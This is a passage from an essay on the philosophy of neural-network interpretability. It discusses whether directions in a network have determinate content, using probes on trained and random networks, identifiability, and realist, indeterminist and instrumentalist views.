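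Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree, and they care partly about what is useful to us. They wouldn't count a representation that plays the role of belief but that we can't measure or interpret. Uniformity also depends on our methods, since better tools could find a single pattern in what now looks like several. This is sensible if we want to decide when to speak of a model's beliefs. It also means a direction that doesn't count as belief-like now could count as belief-like in ten years, even if the network hasn't changed.

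### Does a network consist of nameable features?

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised what he called the *strong feature hypothesis*, the view that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions that each stand for something people can name. Smith thought there was good evidence that networks represent some things along directions, but little that they represent everything this way.

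Some directions may have a clear role that can't be described in terms of the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and we can understand the counter only if we understand the program. It's also unclear how finely to divide concepts. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, we could list six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination. A large enough dictionary might list all nine and miss the simpler structure.

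Smith also drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of *tacit* representation. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it has searched through many positions. We can find the result of the search inside the program, but there may be no place where it represents a reason for the choice. A program must follow some rules without explicitly representing them. Otherwise it would need further rules for using those representations, and so on without end.

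These doubts show that we may look for a name where there isn't one, but not that a particular direction has no content. For example, the counter represents how many steps the program has completed, even if nothing in the input corresponds to it. But Smith also argued that a direction's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may differ from place to place. Suppose one group of later layers uses a direction to write colour words and another uses it to find ripe fruit. The direction could then represent red for the first group and ripeness for the second, and it would have no single correct content.

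### Dead salmon and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were likely to look significant by chance.

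Interpretability methods can also find explanations in networks that have learned nothing. The paper compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 copies with random weights. A result counted as significant at the 5 per cent level only if at most four of the random copies did as well as the trained network.

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT. They did not do significantly better than on the random copies at any layer, although the advantage grew in later layers. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than on the random copies only in the middle layers. For the latitude and longitude of places, the paper kept the trained word representations of a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised the layers after them. A linear probe on the word representations alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location.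 This fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. Probes did slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and clearly better by the end.

Despite these results, the trained networks may still contain the information. Random layers can preserve much of the information in the words, so a probe may read sentiment because "awful" and "wonderful" are still distinguishable. On Dretske's and Millikan's theories, a direction in a random network represents nothing, because no training has given it a function. We can therefore learn about the input from a successful probe without learning what the network represents. Comparing trained networks with random ones helps to detect this, but neither this comparison nor the controls with random labels can distinguish "red" from the day-night rival on day pictures.

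### Identifiability

The paper argues that the deeper problem is a lack of *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if different values would lead to different observations. If we know only that two numbers add up to 7, they could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 5, and seeing the total again wouldn't help us determine which.

In the colour example, no number of day pictures is enough to determine *a* in the score *c* + *a*·*l* + *a*. If there is no noise, a single night picture of known colour is enough.

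Interventions can leave the same kind of tie. In one of the paper's examples, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Explaining the output by A alone, by B alone or by both fits equally well. A preference for simplicity doesn't help, because the two simplest explanations differ only in which copy they mention. But suppose the input is 0 and we set A to 1. The network now outputs 1, which rules out the explanation that mentions only B. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the one that mentions only A, so both copies matter.

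Further tests on a network can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, because an explanation that has failed one test stays ruled out. If another picture or intervention would distinguish two readings of a direction, not knowing which is right is ignorance rather than indeterminacy, even if no one ever runs the test. For example, pictures of red objects under sodium lamps would distinguish "red" from "red except under sodium lamps".

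The descriptions "red, with a mistake about orange cars at dusk" and "red or orange at dusk" can predict the same probe scores and the same effects of every intervention. Only something beyond the network's present behaviour, such as its training history or its designers' purposes, could then make one of them correct. If nothing of that kind does, there is no fact about which description is correct.

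### One correct content that we may not know

Realists about content hold that one reading is correct even if we never find out which. They can point to cases where two readings seemed equally well supported until a further test separated them, as when a single swap distinguished the plain network from the switching one. Often we can't distinguish two readings only because we haven't run the right experiment.

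Realists can also explain mistakes. When the careless network calls a lime red at night, we can tell whether the fault is in the direction or in the later layers only if we know what the direction was supposed to represent. The direction is at fault if it represents red, but if it represents the day-night rival, the later layers are at fault for using it wrongly. An engineer repairing the network has to choose which to work on first.

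Realists need a theory of content, but the available theories disagree even when all the facts about a network are known, as with the ripe green tomato. Realists could use David Lewis's natural properties to break such ties, but this would favour the same reading for every network, whatever its training. The engineer could repair the careless network in either place, so the need for a repair doesn't show that only one diagnosis is correct.

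### Content that is indeterminate among some rivals

Others conclude that the facts only partly settle a direction's content. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues that no existing theory based on information or function picks out content as precise as we usually assume mental states have.

This is most convincing for the careless network after training on day pictures alone. No night picture affected its weights, and its later layers were never trained to describe one. If its designers didn't think about night pictures either, it's hard to see what could make a high score for a lime at night correct or mistaken. Similarly, a town that banned "carriages" from a park in 1850 may not have settled whether the ban covers electric scooters.

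A direction whose content is indeterminate in this way can still give mistaken scores. A low score for a tomato by day is a mistake whether the direction represents red or the day-night rival, so we can call it one without choosing between them. We should withhold the word "mistake" only where a score would be mistaken on some of the remaining readings and correct on others. The view also implies that content becomes more definite as training becomes more varied, which seems right.

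Realists can reply that philosophers' failure to agree on a theory doesn't show that no theory is correct. This is fair, and if a network trained on varied pictures and uses the direction in many ways, the facts may rule out all but one reading. For the network that trained only on daytime pictures, there may be no fact that even a better theory could use to choose between readings.

### Labels as tools for prediction

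Instrumentalists judge a label by how well it helps us predict and control a network, and don't ask whether it is correct in any further sense. If a direction follows the day-night rival, "red" may still be the best label for someone who sorts product photographs taken in a brightly lit studio, but it would be a bad one for someone who monitors street cameras. We can explain both judgements without deciding what the direction really represents.

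This doesn't make the choice of label arbitrary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that a network has no single correct explanation, but that once we choose the questions, the allowed kinds of explanation and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanation does best. Williams and colleagues similarly reject the search for one true way of dividing a network into parts. For example, a larger sparse autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones. This looks like a failure only if we assume there is one true list of features. Otherwise, the broad feature may be better for one purpose and the narrow ones for another.

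The main objection to instrumentalism is that it doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. If we have checked a direction only on daytime pictures, "red" and its day-night rival have been equally useful so far, and we can't infer from their past usefulness which will work better on night pictures. An instrumentalist can wait for the night pictures and then choose, but someone who needs to rely on the label before checking them has to project one of the two predicates.
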